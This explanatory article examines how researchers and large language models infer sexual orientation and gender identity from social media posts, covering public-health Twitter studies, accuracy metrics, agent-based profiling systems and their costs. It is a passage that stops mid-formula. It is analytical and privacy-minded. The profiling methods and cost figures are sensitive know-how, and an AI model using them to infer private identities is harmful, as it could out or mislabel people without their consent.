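# Inferring sexual orientation and gender identity from social media posts with large language models: accuracy, privacy and misuse

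## What is being guessed: identities, self-descriptions and indirect cues

Attribute inference means using information about someone to derive a personal characteristic they have not stated. On social media, this information is mostly text: posts, replies, and the short self-description (the bio) at the top of a profile. Researchers have used it to try to infer age, gender, income and many other characteristics, and some have tried to infer sexual orientation and gender identity. Until recently, this required word lists, hand-built search patterns or a purpose-built classifier. Now anyone can paste a stranger's posts into a chatbot and ask. The answer can expose something the person had kept private or, if it is wrong, attribute to them an identity they don't have.

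Such a chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. Training repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers using an enormous quantity of writing, and the program learns which words tend to go together and in what settings. Further training gets it to follow instructions, so it can answer questions about a text that a user gives it. An older tool, such as a search for the phrase "I am gay", only shows whether the phrase appears, while an LLM can produce a fluent answer even about posts that never mention anyone's orientation.

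### Orientation, gender identity and the single label

*Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) is a National Academies report, requested by the US National Institutes of Health, on how surveys, forms and clinics should ask about these characteristics. It divides sexual orientation into attraction, behaviour and identity. Attraction covers which genders a person is drawn to and how strongly, if at all. Behaviour covers whom the person has sex with. Identity is the person's own sense of their sexuality, usually expressed in a word such as gay, straight, bisexual or queer.

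Attraction, behavior and identity match for many people but not for many others, and the mismatch is large enough that the size of the group depends on which is measured. Bennett, DuBose and colleagues (2024), in *Population Percentage and Population Size of Men Who Have Sex With Men*, pooled five US surveys and found that 3.3% of men reported sex with another man in the past year, 6.2% reported ever having had it, and 3.4% identified as gay or bisexual. The figure for attraction was 4.9%, or 9.3% including men who said they were "mostly attracted to women". The 3.3% and the 3.4% are not exactly the same men, since in one of the surveys between 4.4% and 5.9% of the men who identified as straight had had sex with a man.

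The gap between heterosexual identity and reported attraction is wider for women than for men. In *Prevalence of Sexual Orientation Across 28 Nations*, an average of 90.7% of women across countries identified as heterosexual, but only 66.2% reported being predominantly not attracted to women. The corresponding averages for men were 90.0% and 82.6%. Identifying as gay or lesbian does not always mean exclusive same-sex attraction either. In the survey data behind *Mainly heterosexual, bisexual, or other*, two thirds of the older adults who identified as gay or lesbian reported attraction only to their own sex.

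Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. A transgender (trans) person's gender identity differs from the sex recorded at their birth, while a cisgender (cis) person's corresponds to it. "Nonbinary" is an umbrella term for identities other than man or woman. Gender identity does not determine sexual orientation, and trans people, like cis people, can be straight, gay, bisexual or anything else.

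A "yes" under a single yes/no label for "LGBTQ+" can record different facts about different people, as four invented examples show. Marcus calls himself bisexual, has been married to a woman for twenty years and has never slept with a man. He fits the label by identity. Tom calls himself straight and sometimes has sex with men, so he fits by behaviour but not by identity. Most versions of the label leave him out, although he is the one a clinic offering HIV prevention would most want to reach. Dana is a trans woman who is attracted only to men and calls herself straight. She fits because of her gender, while her orientation is heterosexual. Ellen transitioned in the 1980s and thinks of herself simply as a woman. In the National Academies' terms, she has transgender experience but not a transgender identity, and whether she fits the label depends on who is asking and why.

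Merging identities into one category causes practical problems even for well-meaning users. Heslin, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a natural language-processing application for LGBTQ+ status*, built a tool that searches mental health records in south London and gives a single yes or no for LGBTQ+ status. They warn that the single category can hide real differences. For example, earlier research in London found that lesbian and bisexual women did worse after psychological therapy than heterosexual women, while gay, bisexual and heterosexual men did equally well.

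By contrast, older work on gender used too few categories. *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age* (O'Connor, Golder and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 74 studies that predicted Twitter users' age or gender. All the studies that predicted gender classified people as male or female, and three added a category for organisations or brands. None included a nonbinary category, so these systems could not classify nonbinary people correctly.

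### Reading, guessing and labelling

Talk of "detecting" LGBTQ+ users runs together four acts that someone, or some program, can perform on an account:

- Reading a self-disclosure. The user has said what they are, as in "I'm bi and tired of explaining it". The job is comprehension, and one can get it wrong, but the information is there in the text.
- Reading a statement of support. The user has taken a position on LGBTQ+ people or their rights. That is information about the user's opinions.
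- Guessing from indirect cues. An indirect cue is anything in a text that is statistically associated with an identity but does not state it: a turn of phrase, a favourite singer, a habit with emoji.
- Assigning a label. Someone enters "gay" or "LGBTQ+" against the account in a spreadsheet or database. Any of the other acts can supply the entry, and the entry itself usually carries no trace of which one did.

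Strictly speaking, only guessing from indirect cues is attribute inference. But people who later see and use the label can't tell from it whether it came from a plain declaration, a misread joke or a guess based on musical taste.

A rainbow flag in a bio may disclose the user's sexual orientation or gender identity, show support for a friend, or be there because an employer suggested it in June. Heslin and colleagues had to write rules for a similar problem when people labelled text for their tool. Labellers marked a passage as positive if the patient used LGBTQ+ services or support groups, but as irrelevant if the patient was going to an LGBTQ+ event, because that was not enough information. Under the same rule, a flag would be a statement of support at most, and concluding from it that the user is gay would be a guess based on an indirect cue.

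Pronouns in a bio show how someone wants to be referred to, but they are a limited guide to identity. *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions* (2023) used the pronoun lists of more than two million Twitter users to sort them by gender expression, but warns that pronouns are proxies and do not establish whether someone is, for example, a man or a nonbinary person. In *Pronoun Lists in Profile Bios Display Increased Prevalence*, Tucker and Jones (2023) found that "she/her" and "he/him" made up 81.6% of the pronoun lists in US bios in 2022. Both cis and trans people use these pronouns, so most lists do not distinguish the two groups, and none discloses sexual orientation.

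Pronouns in a bio are some evidence of sexual orientation or gender identity, since Tucker and Jones found words for gender and sexual identity unusually often in the same bios. But they also found the vocabulary of left-wing politics there. According to Pew Research Center's *Jobs, hobbies top the list*, 4% of US adults on Twitter listed pronouns in early 2022, including 6% of Democrats and none of the Republicans in the sample. A guess that relies on pronouns will probably misclassify many straight, cis progressives.

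Some posts disclose the identity of someone other than the writer. "Proud mum of a trans son" clearly discloses the son's identity, but a careless reader would mark the mother as trans. Even a correct reading reveals something about the son, who may never have agreed to the post. Heslin and colleagues list this error of attribution among their tool's most common false positives, in passages where the keyword referred to a parent, or to a brother who had been bullied for being gay.

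Users sometimes delete a self-description after a dataset has recorded it. Suppose a bio contained the word "bi" in 2021 and no longer does. The user may have changed how they identify, started a job with an intrusive manager, moved back in with their parents, or just needed the space for something else. Reading the archived "bi" involves no inference, but it uses information that the person has withdrawn. Tucker and Jones use an estimate that bios change about once a year on average, and a label taken from an old bio doesn't change with it. Researchers have handled this in various ways, none of them complete. *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions* recorded each bio at the time of the user's first collected tweet, then left out of its final sample anyone who had since removed their public profile. That respects the choice of people who left the platform, but not of someone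 who stayed and deleted one word. In their review, O'Connor and colleagues discuss deletion mainly as a problem for reusing datasets, which shrink as users delete tweets.

### What the Twitter health studies found, and how they scored it

The best-documented attempts to find such disclosures in bulk come from public health research. None of the Twitter studies below used an LLM to find them, but the studies are useful here because they published their definitions and checked their results by hand, including the mistakes.

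Klein, Meanley and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Using Twitter for PrEP-Related Interventions*, looked for men in the United States who had said on Twitter that they were gay, bisexual or men who have sex with men. Between September 2020 and January 2021 they collected more than 3 million tweets containing relevant keywords. Most such tweets are not self-reports, so the team wrote search patterns for phrases people use about themselves, and removed retweets, quotations and headlines. The patterns matched tweets by 6,358 users whom the team could place in the United States, and the bios of 4,127. After removing duplicates, they had 10,043 people.

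How many of these were right? To answer that one needs ground truth, the answer against which to score a guess. Ideally it is the person's own statement. The review by O'Connor and colleagues calls asking the user directly the most reliable way to get it, and nobody asked these 10,043. Instead two annotators read 500 of the matching tweets and 500 of the matching bios and judged whether each contained a genuine self-report. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure that discounts agreement by luck and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect). They accepted 847 of the 1,000. This gives the precision, the share of flagged cases that really have the characteristic:

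precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 847 / (847 + 153) ≈ 0.85

The 0.85 means that annotators judged 85% of the matched texts to be self-reports. It does not measure whether those self-reports were true, though there is little reason to think that many men falsely announce that they are gay.

Part of the 15% error rate comes from how the study defined its category, and would disappear under a different definition. One false positive was a misreading of a tweet in memory of Matthew Shepard, the victim of an anti-gay hate crime, in which the words "gay male" described him and not the writer. Another was the bio of a man who described himself as a gay trans man. The pattern's match was correct, but it counted as an error because the study excluded transgender and nonbinary people. Most of the false positives among the bios were of this second kind.

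The later paper *Mpox Discourse on Twitter by Sexual Minority Men and Gender-Diverse Individuals* (Wang, O'Connor and colleagues, 2024) included gender-diverse people in its category, so the gay trans man would have qualified. The study checked the bios and past tweets of the 2,687 members of the same cohort who had tweeted about mpox, and kept 2,326 of them (86.6%). This is close to the earlier 85%, but the sample and the evidence that annotators looked at were different, so the similarity doesn't show that the two figures measure the same thing.

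Klein, Spiegel and colleagues (2025), in *Health-Related Concerns of Anti-LGBTQ+ Legislation*, started from an enlarged cohort of 23,276 users. They validated by hand the 339 who had posted the kind of concern they were studying, and confirmed 288 of them (85%) as sexual minority men. They also published a neat example of a false positive. A user praises a professional American football player for the courage to come out, and the tweet contains the phrase "as a gay man", about the player. Taken alone, the tweet tells us nothing about its author's orientation. As it happens, the same author had written fourteen months earlier about his own coming of age as a gay man in the 1980s. The method misread the tweet and was right about the user. Anyone comparing error rates has to ask which of the two a study counted. (The age-detection tool slipped on the same man, matching a tweet in which he mentioned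 his 23 years of living in San Francisco.)

A simpler method is to search for single words, without considering how they are used. In *Investigation of Geographic and Macrolevel Variations in LGBTQ Patient Experiences*, Hswen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied about 1.4 million users who had tweeted about health care, and classified them as LGBTQ if their bios contained any word from a short list. The list included "gay", which also appears in the bios of allies and campaigners, and "cis", which means not trans. A straight woman who described herself as cis was therefore classified as LGBTQ. The team inspected 200 of the flagged bios and agreed with the classification in 162 cases (81%).

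| Study | What people checked by hand | Confirmed | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 tweets and bios | 847 (85%) | A self-report of being a gay or bisexual man, or a man who has sex with men; trans and nonbinary people excluded |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,687 users | 2,326 (87%) | A self-report of being a sexual minority man or gender-diverse |
| Klein and colleagues, 2025 | 339 users | 288 (85%) | A self-report of being a sexual minority man |
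| Hswen and colleagues | 200 bios | 162 (81%) | An LGBTQ user, in the inspectors' judgement |

The word list did surprisingly well. With a sample of only 200, the four-point gap could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the hand-built patterns were more precise. The list probably did well partly because people mostly use a bio to describe themselves, as Tucker and Jones also observed, so a word on its own is more reliable evidence there than in a tweet. It probably also helped that "LGBTQ" is a broader category than "gay or bisexual man, not trans". Even with a score of 81%, a word list that includes "cis" can be a bad definition of LGBTQ.

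Precision also leaves out everyone the method missed. None of these Twitter studies measured recall, the share of people with the characteristic whom the system flags. Hswen and colleagues put every user without a listed word into the non-LGBTQ group and acknowledged that they could not quantify how accurate this was. They argued that the group would be no more than 4.5% LGBTQ, the national share they cited. If 4.5% of all their users were LGBTQ, that would be about 62,000 people, but the word list flagged only 13,689. Recall would then be 22% if every flag were correct, and about 18% at 81% precision. These figures are only illustrative, because the 4.5% is an assumption and Twitter users are not a national sample. Still, most LGBTQ people do not put it in their bio, so a bio that doesn't mention it is very weak evidence that someone is straight and cis.

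To measure recall, someone has to label the negatives too. Heslin and colleagues did this for their health records tool, which they built on BERT, an early language model far smaller than the ones behind today's chatbots. Their test set held 2,000 short passages, of which 305 confirmed that the patient was LGBTQ+. The model found 93% of those (a recall of 0.93), and 95% of the passages it flagged were correct. The usual way to put the two numbers into one is the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

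F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.95 × 0.93 / (0.95 + 0.93) ≈ 0.94

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A system with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.20 has an F1 of 0.32, while the ordinary average of the two is 0.53. When a system chooses among several classes, researchers often report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes and so gives a small class as much weight as a large one.

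The 0.94 was measured on 2,000 passages that all contained an LGBTQ+ keyword, so a patient whose notes never used one could not count as a miss. When the team ran the model over the whole database and had an outside checker review 100 sentences, accuracy was 84%. The notes were also written by clinicians about patients, in a professional register very different from that of Twitter, so the score can't be assumed to hold for social media posts. The difficulty people had with labelling probably does carry over. Two human coders working separately agreed on 76% of the passages when choosing among four categories (positive, negative, unclear, irrelevant). A third coder settled the rest, so the ground truth behind a score can depend on a tie-break. Agreement was 90% once the team had collapsed the categories into yes and no.

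### Why researchers wanted the data, and what consent they had

The 2022 cohort began as an HIV prevention project. PrEP is medication that is highly effective at preventing HIV infection, but far fewer American men take it than could benefit. Some men, especially younger ones, find it hard to tell a doctor that they have sex with men. Klein and colleagues proposed to reach them on Twitter with targeted messages or advertisements. To check whether the cohort matched the need for PrEP, they used automatic tools to estimate users' locations and ages, from 13 upwards. They located 6,240 users down to the county. Of the users they could place in a state, 58% lived in the ten states with the most new HIV diagnoses.

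The method fits the aim awkwardly, because HIV risk depends on behaviour and the patterns mostly found identity. The cohort would never include Tom, from the invented cases above, but it would include a gay man who has been celibate for a decade. This is a fair example of why the National Academies advise against using one component of orientation as a proxy for another.

The follow-up studies used the same kind of list for other purposes. Wang and colleagues wanted to know what the people most affected by mpox, rather than the general public, were saying about vaccines and stigma. The 2025 study looked for health worries about anti-LGBTQ+ bills. Hswen and colleagues compared how LGBTQ and other patients felt about their care, because surveys seldom reach enough LGBTQ people to make that comparison. These are good reasons to use such lists, and the questions are hard to answer in other ways.

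None of the three cohort studies reports asking users for consent. University review boards exempted all three, the first two expressly under a US rule for publicly available data. Wang and colleagues, whose team included LGBTQI+ members, reworded the tweets they quoted to make a search less likely to identify the users, kept the data behind passwords and did not publish the dataset. The examples in the 2025 study were also slightly paraphrased. In London, Heslin and colleagues had no individual consent either, but their records were de-identified, a committee chaired by a patient approved the project, and patients who had registered an opt-out were excluded. Twitter users in the cohorts had no comparable way to opt out, except by deleting their posts before the researchers collected them.

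The National Academies' principles go further than this: people should identify themselves wherever possible, give well-informed consent, and face no penalty for refusing. Those principles address surveys, forms and clinics, where people are asked directly, and one can argue that a man who posts publicly that he is gay has already answered. O'Connor and colleagues cite research in which social media users were mostly unworried about, or even in favour of, scientific use of their posts. But agreeing that scientists may study tweets is not the same as agreeing to be put on a list of gay and bisexual men, with an estimated age and county, so that a health campaign can send them messages about HIV medication.

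## How a language model infers a personal characteristic from posts

People were predicting sexual orientation from social media data well before chatbots existed, without analysing anything users had written. Two MIT students, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, described one such method in *Gaydar*, a 2009 article in *First Monday* (volume 14, number 10). They analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network and found that the share of a user's friends who identified as gay men was strongly correlated with the user's own orientation. According to the data blog FlowingData, gay men had on average around seven times more gay friends than straight men did. The students put the share of gay friends into a logistic regression, a formula that turns one or more numbers into a probability, and could then guess the orientation of a man who had left it blank.

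The students checked the program's guesses against some users they privately knew to be gay. Times Higher Education's *'Too much information'* reported that the program had classed all of these men as gay. A program that called every man gay would have passed the same test, because it measures only recall among men the students knew to be gay. It does not measure how many straight men the program misclassified. ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook* reported that the students could not verify all their predictions.

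Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. They made a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, then compressed the columns into composite scores (30 for orientation). They fitted a logistic regression to predict orientation from these scores and tested it on users left out of the fitting. The orientation labels came from the "Interested in" field on users' profiles. The model had only two classes, homosexual and heterosexual, so it could not classify anyone as bisexual.

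The study is often summarised as predicting orientation with 88% accuracy for men and 75% for women. Those figures are a measure called AUC (area under the curve), which has a specific meaning:

AUC = the probability that a randomly chosen gay man gets a higher score than a randomly chosen straight man

An AUC of 0.88 means that, given one gay man and one man who isn't gay, the model would pick out the gay man 88% of the time. Someone guessing a stranger's orientation has no such pair to compare. In the sample, 4.3% of the men were labelled homosexual, and we can't work out from the AUC alone how many of the men the model flagged would have that label.

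Still, the study is good evidence that ordinary behaviour carries some information about orientation. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions mostly relied on likes of popular pages that were weakly correlated with being gay.

### Why a text predictor learns about authors

Both earlier methods needed a training set, a large group of people whose orientation the researchers already knew. Predicting a different characteristic meant collecting data on that characteristic too. The data also had to fit a fixed table, so a system built on Likes could not use a paragraph about someone's weekend. An LLM removes both requirements. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone with an off-the-shelf model can give it the posts without collecting a large training set.

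A language model's ability to infer personal characteristics probably comes from learning to predict text, because what people write next depends partly on who they are. If a post begins "Popped to the chemist on my lunch break", the writer is probably British, so "queue" is more likely to follow than "line", and any price is more likely to be in pounds. A model that picks up on this will predict the rest of the post better, and training strengthens whatever improves its predictions. Over an enormous amount of text, training rewards sensitivity to a writer's country, age, job and much else, without anyone having to label writers by these characteristics.

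The same goes for orientation. After "my husband and I", the words "as two dads" are plausible if the writer is a man and very unlikely if the writer is a woman, so it helps to keep track of the writer's gender as well as the partner's. A model that does both can conclude that a man is married to a man even if he never calls himself gay. (He may be bisexual, and the husband doesn't settle that.)

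Researchers can look for information about a writer inside a model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. If the probe can predict the writer's gender for texts that weren't in its training data, those numbers contain information about gender. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, ran a similar experiment on fragments of Reddit comments by authors tagged with characteristics such as gender, country of origin and personality type. They used an embedding model, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, to convert each fragment, and then trained simple classifiers on the lists. The classifiers often did better than a naive guess, although the results depended on the attribute and the comment's topic.

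So even the numerical summary of a short comment can contain information about the author that they did not mean to reveal. But the experiment tested an embedding model, so it doesn't show that a chatbot encodes the same information or would use it when answering a question about the writer.

### How weak cues add up

Most posts reveal very little about their author. An inference from a long history can nevertheless be strong, and a standard formula from probability theory explains why. The strength of a cue is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common it is among people with the characteristic than among people without it. If the cues are independent, their ratios multiply:

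final odds = starting odds × ratio of cue 1 × ratio of cue 2 × …

Suppose each cue is 1.5 times more common among people with the characteristic than among people without it. Starting from even odds, a single cue is nearly useless, since it raises the probability only from 50% to 60%. Five independent cues multiply the odds by 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, which raises the probability to 88%.

The result depends heavily on the cues being independent. Five posts about the same musical are closer to one cue than to five, and counting them as one brings the probability back to 60%. An LLM does not use this formula and may not discount repetition properly. The starting odds are also well below even for a characteristic that only a small minority of people have.

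Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, measured how much combining guesses from several texts improves accuracy. They collected up to 100 recent comments from each of 1,992 Reddit users and merged each user's comments from the same forum into one text. OpenAI's GPT-4o then guessed from each text whether the user was a Republican or a Democrat, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. On texts from non-political forums, the macro F1 was 0.606, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The score rose to 0.799 when the researchers combined the guesses about each user by majority vote, counting only the texts with the highest confidence.

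Across all the texts, the guesses in which the model reported the lowest confidence were about as good as a coin toss, while those with the highest confidence scored above 0.8. Much of the gain therefore probably came from ignoring the many posts that contained nothing useful. On a second dataset, from the site Debate.org, the same procedure raised the score on non-political texts from about 0.62 to only 0.685.

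The Reddit users were also unusually partisan, since the team picked people whose comments had consistently won approval in a forum for conservatives or one for Democrats. On Debate.org, texts about religion revealed a user's politics almost as well as texts about politics did, while texts about sport, music, fashion and films revealed less. The most revealing topics may well be different for sexual orientation, so we can't assume the same ranking applies.

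### Asking for a guess and getting reasons

Staab and colleagues made this kind of inference widely known with an experiment on 520 public Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments written from 2012 to early 2016. Using a fixed template, they gave the model each user's comments and instructed it to infer a list of characteristics, with its three best guesses for each, in order, and an explanation of its reasoning. In the paper's opening example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a nasty intersection, and GPT-4 infers that the commuter is in Melbourne, explaining that drivers there are known for this manoeuvre.

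The eight characteristics were age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. Bigger models did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66%.

The researchers scored GPT-4's answers against their own labels, which they made by reading the profiles with the help of forum names and, for the harder cases, a search engine. They kept the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain", but did not check them with the users. The 85.5% is therefore the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about things those readers felt able to judge.

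The researchers assigned a sex to only 311 of the 520 users, and were at least quite certain about 279. The 97.8% figure leaves out everyone else, including all the users whose comments gave no indication of their sex. The researchers also put 233 of the 311 labels in the two easiest of five grades of difficulty. Some of what the study calls inference is therefore closer to reading a self-disclosure than to guessing from indirect cues.

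The reasons a model gives for a guess can sound convincing even if they aren't what produced it. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes the reasons easier to check. The system turns a user's posts into a network of extracted facts, each linked to the post it came from, and cites items in that network whenever it makes a guess. Someone checking the guess can then read the cited posts, or delete them and see whether the guess changes.

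GraphProfiler was tested on PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit histories. The correct answers came from flair, the short tags that users display beside their names, which is better ground truth than a researcher's impression. Comments that directly disclosed the answer were filtered out. For 208 users, GraphProfiler got 80.8% of ages and 88.5% of sexes right, or 84.6% overall. An age range counted as right if it contained the user's age.

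Models typically cited only about 3% of a user's posts for each guess. When a model saw just those posts, it was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% when it saw the same number of random posts from the same user. Deleting the cited posts also reduced accuracy far more than deleting random ones. So the cited posts did matter, though about half the time they weren't enough by themselves.

People are not very strict when they judge whether posts support a guess about their author. Two annotators, who didn't know which sets of posts the system had cited and which were random, said the posts supported the guess in 85% of their judgements of cited sets and 33% of their judgements of random sets. Some random sets will have contained real evidence, but an LLM judging the same cases accepted only 18% of the random sets. Someone who reads a stranger's posts with a conclusion already in mind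 can probably find support for it fairly often.

Khan and colleagues also report 86.7% on SynthPAI, a benchmark with the same eight characteristics as Staab's study. Researchers made it by giving LLMs invented profiles and having them write comments to one another. This avoids exposing real people, but it means one model is detecting cues that another wrote. That may not matter much for inferring a person's city. In a similar benchmark for orientation, though, the comments from invented gay users might reflect a model's stereotype of how gay people write, and a high score would then mostly show that the models share that stereotype.

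### Agents that collect the posts themselves

In the experiments so far, a researcher collected the posts and gave them to the model. An agent, an LLM that can use tools and carry out several steps by itself, can also collect the posts. AutoProfiler, the system Du, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, divides the work among four agents. One selects the next step, one fetches the user's posts through the platform's official interface, one extracts personal details, and one merges them into a profile and resolves contradictions. They process the posts ten at a time until none are left. Each detail comes with supporting evidence and a confidence score.

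The team profiled 250 very active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each, and obtained an average of 86 details per person. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 details by hand and accepted every one that the system had rated 4 or 5 for confidence. Like Staab and colleagues, they could check the details only against their own reading of the posts, because they didn't know the truth about these users.

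The Twitter test had somewhat more reliable answers to check against. It covered the 100 most-followed individual accounts, 20 privacy researchers and 100 PhD students, with names and places masked in their tweets. GPT-4's accuracy was 86% for the celebrities, 88% for the researchers and 90% for the students. For the two academic groups, the team checked the details against people's public web pages. For the celebrities, the team used another copy of GPT-4 to check whether the profile matched the model's existing information about them, which is a weaker test.

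Du and colleagues argue that giving a model all the posts at once works poorly, and in their experiments AutoProfiler clearly beat Staab's simpler method on SynthPAI. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and their own scoring rules and found almost no difference (88.3% for AutoProfiler and 88.7% for the simple method). On PANDORA, the simple method did better than either of the elaborate systems. It failed for seven users whose histories were too long, while AutoProfiler finished only 144 of the 208 users. Dividing the task seems to matter less than Du's results suggest, and a single request to a capable model may be enough for most accounts.

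In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only an X handle and asked them to find the account on the web and infer the user's age, gender, socioeconomic status and political orientation. The team first created 48 artificial accounts with posts written by GPT-4o, but X suspended 21 of them, and the remaining 27 are too few to support firm conclusions. The second test is more useful. It covered 1,384 real users who had given their handles and demographic details in a 2018 survey, so the models' answers could be checked against the users' own.

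OpenAI's GPT-4o scored above 50% on every question, and o3 did so on every question except politics. The researchers call this well above chance, since every question except gender had three or four possible answers. But some answers were far more common than others. "Adult" covered everyone from 25 to 64, and the median age of the survey's original sample was 33, so a program that always answered "adult" would almost certainly have scored above 50%.

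The prompts required the models to choose from a list and add nothing else. For gender, the list was female and male, the same limitation as in the older Twitter studies. It had no "can't tell" option, which the models needed because they also classified suspended accounts from only a name and a profile picture. They did about as well on gender for those accounts as for live ones, which suggests that they relied largely on first names.

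An agent with a search engine may be able to look up a personal characteristic instead of inferring it. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish attribute inference from attribute aggregation, where a model finds the fact among scattered public sources. For example, an agent might find an old student newspaper interview in which a man talks about coming out. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, tested a system that does both. It built profiles from little more than a name and an affiliation, with over 90% factual accuracy, in under ten minutes and for less than $3 each.

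Staab and colleagues estimated that an LLM can profile people from their posts alone at a hundredth of the cost of a human profiler and in 1/240 of the time. AutoProfiler needed about 30 seconds and $0.59 per Twitter user at GPT-4's June 2024 prices, while a person took around an hour, at an estimated cost of $30. For 10,000 accounts, that comes to $5,900 and three and a half days, compared with $300,000 and 10,000 hours of work. At these prices, it's feasible to profile everyone who follows an account and decide afterwards who is interesting, whereas before LLMs someone needed a reason to spend an hour on a particular stranger.

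### What was tested, and what carries over

None of these LLM studies reports how often a model was right about someone's sexual orientation, or about whether someone was trans.

| Study | Whose posts | Characteristics | Where the right answers came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | 520 Reddit users | Age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth, income | The researchers' reading of the posts |
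| Lee and colleagues | 3,511 Debate.org users and 1,992 Reddit users | Political alignment | Users' own statements (Debate.org); the forum where they were popular (Reddit) |
| Du and colleagues | 250 Reddit users and 220 Twitter users | Anything the system found; no separate score for orientation | The researchers' reading (Reddit); public information or GPT-4's knowledge (Twitter) |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | 1,384 X users | Age, gender, socioeconomic status, political orientation | Users' survey answers |
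| Khan and colleagues | 269 synthetic users and 208 Reddit users | Staab's eight (synthetic); age and sex (Reddit) | Benchmark labels (synthetic); users' own tags (Reddit) |

Du and colleagues sorted the details AutoProfiler found into ten categories. One category is "Secrets", and their examples of it include sexual orientation and past traumas. The error rate they report for this category measures how often GPT-4 filed a detail under the wrong heading. A false claim that someone is gay would not count as an error if it was filed under "Secrets".

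The findings on searching and cost probably also apply to sexual orientation. A model that can find someone's occupation in 800 comments can presumably also find the one comment in which he mentions his boyfriend. If someone disclosed their orientation once, years ago, in a forum they have since forgotten, a model can probably now find it cheaply. The models in these studies are also old by now, and Du and colleagues got better results with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.

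Accuracy at guessing location from indirect cues may not carry over to sexual orientation. Traffic rules tie the hook turn closely to Melbourne, while a taste in music is much weaker evidence that someone is gay. People also seldom try to hide which city they commute in, but a man who isn't out may avoid certain topics or invent a girlfriend. Even a better model can't recover what he has kept out of his posts, and it may infer from the invented girlfriend that he is straight. The likes study is direct evidence that indirect cues carry some information about orientation, but it used Facebook pages rather than writing, and the signal was weaker for women. The next section covers a test on dating profiles, which addresses the question more directly.

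The high scores for sex or gender are even weaker evidence that a model can infer gender identity. If a model reads a few hundred posts by Dana, the trans woman from the invented cases in the previous section, and answers "female", it is correct but has not identified her as trans. A system could get every user's gender right in this way and still be unable to identify any trans users. Testing whether it can identify them would require a separate evaluation with trans and cis users who had stated their identities, because Staab's 97.8% and GraphProfiler's 88.5% do not measure that ability.

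## Accuracy, base rates and false positives

Only one published experiment seems to have compared an LLM's guesses about people's sexual orientation with what those people had reported. In 2024, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 essays from 2012 OkCupid dating profiles and asked it to infer each user's orientation, gender, age, education and ethnicity. The model did well on gender, but it did worse on orientation than a program that always answers "straight" would.

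### The OkCupid test

The essays came from a teaching dataset that Kim and Escobedo-Land (2015) published, with OkCupid's permission, in *OkCupid Data for Introductory Statistics and Data Science Courses*. It contained the profiles of 59,946 people living within 25 miles of San Francisco. The profiles included answers to ten essay prompts, such as what the user did on a typical Friday night. Each user also picked one of two sexes and one of three orientations (straight, gay or bisexual).

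GPT-3.5 was given about 300 words per author, and most of the experiments used 300 authors. The researchers excluded profiles with words that revealed the author's gender. They didn't do the same for orientation, so an essay containing the word "gay" could stay in, which should have made orientation easier to infer correctly.

| Characteristic | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score | Brier score after calibration |
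|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (30 or under, or over 30) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The baseline does not use the essay and gives every author the same forecast, which is the share of each answer in the population. Its accuracy therefore equals the share of people who gave the most common answer.

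The Brier score measures how good a forecast's probabilities are, and lower is better. For each author, it adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the truth, where the true answer counts as 1 and the others as 0. Suppose a model gives 70% to straight, 20% to bisexual and 10% to gay. If the author is straight, the score is

(0.7 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.14

If the author is gay, the same forecast scores 1.34. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that puts 100% on a wrong answer scores 2. Unlike accuracy, the Brier score penalizes a confident error much more than a narrow miss. On age, for example, GPT-3.5 was right more often than the baseline but had a slightly worse Brier score, which is a sign of overconfidence.

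The two baseline figures for orientation don't fit together. If a forecast gives everyone the population shares p₁, p₂ and p₃, its average score is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)

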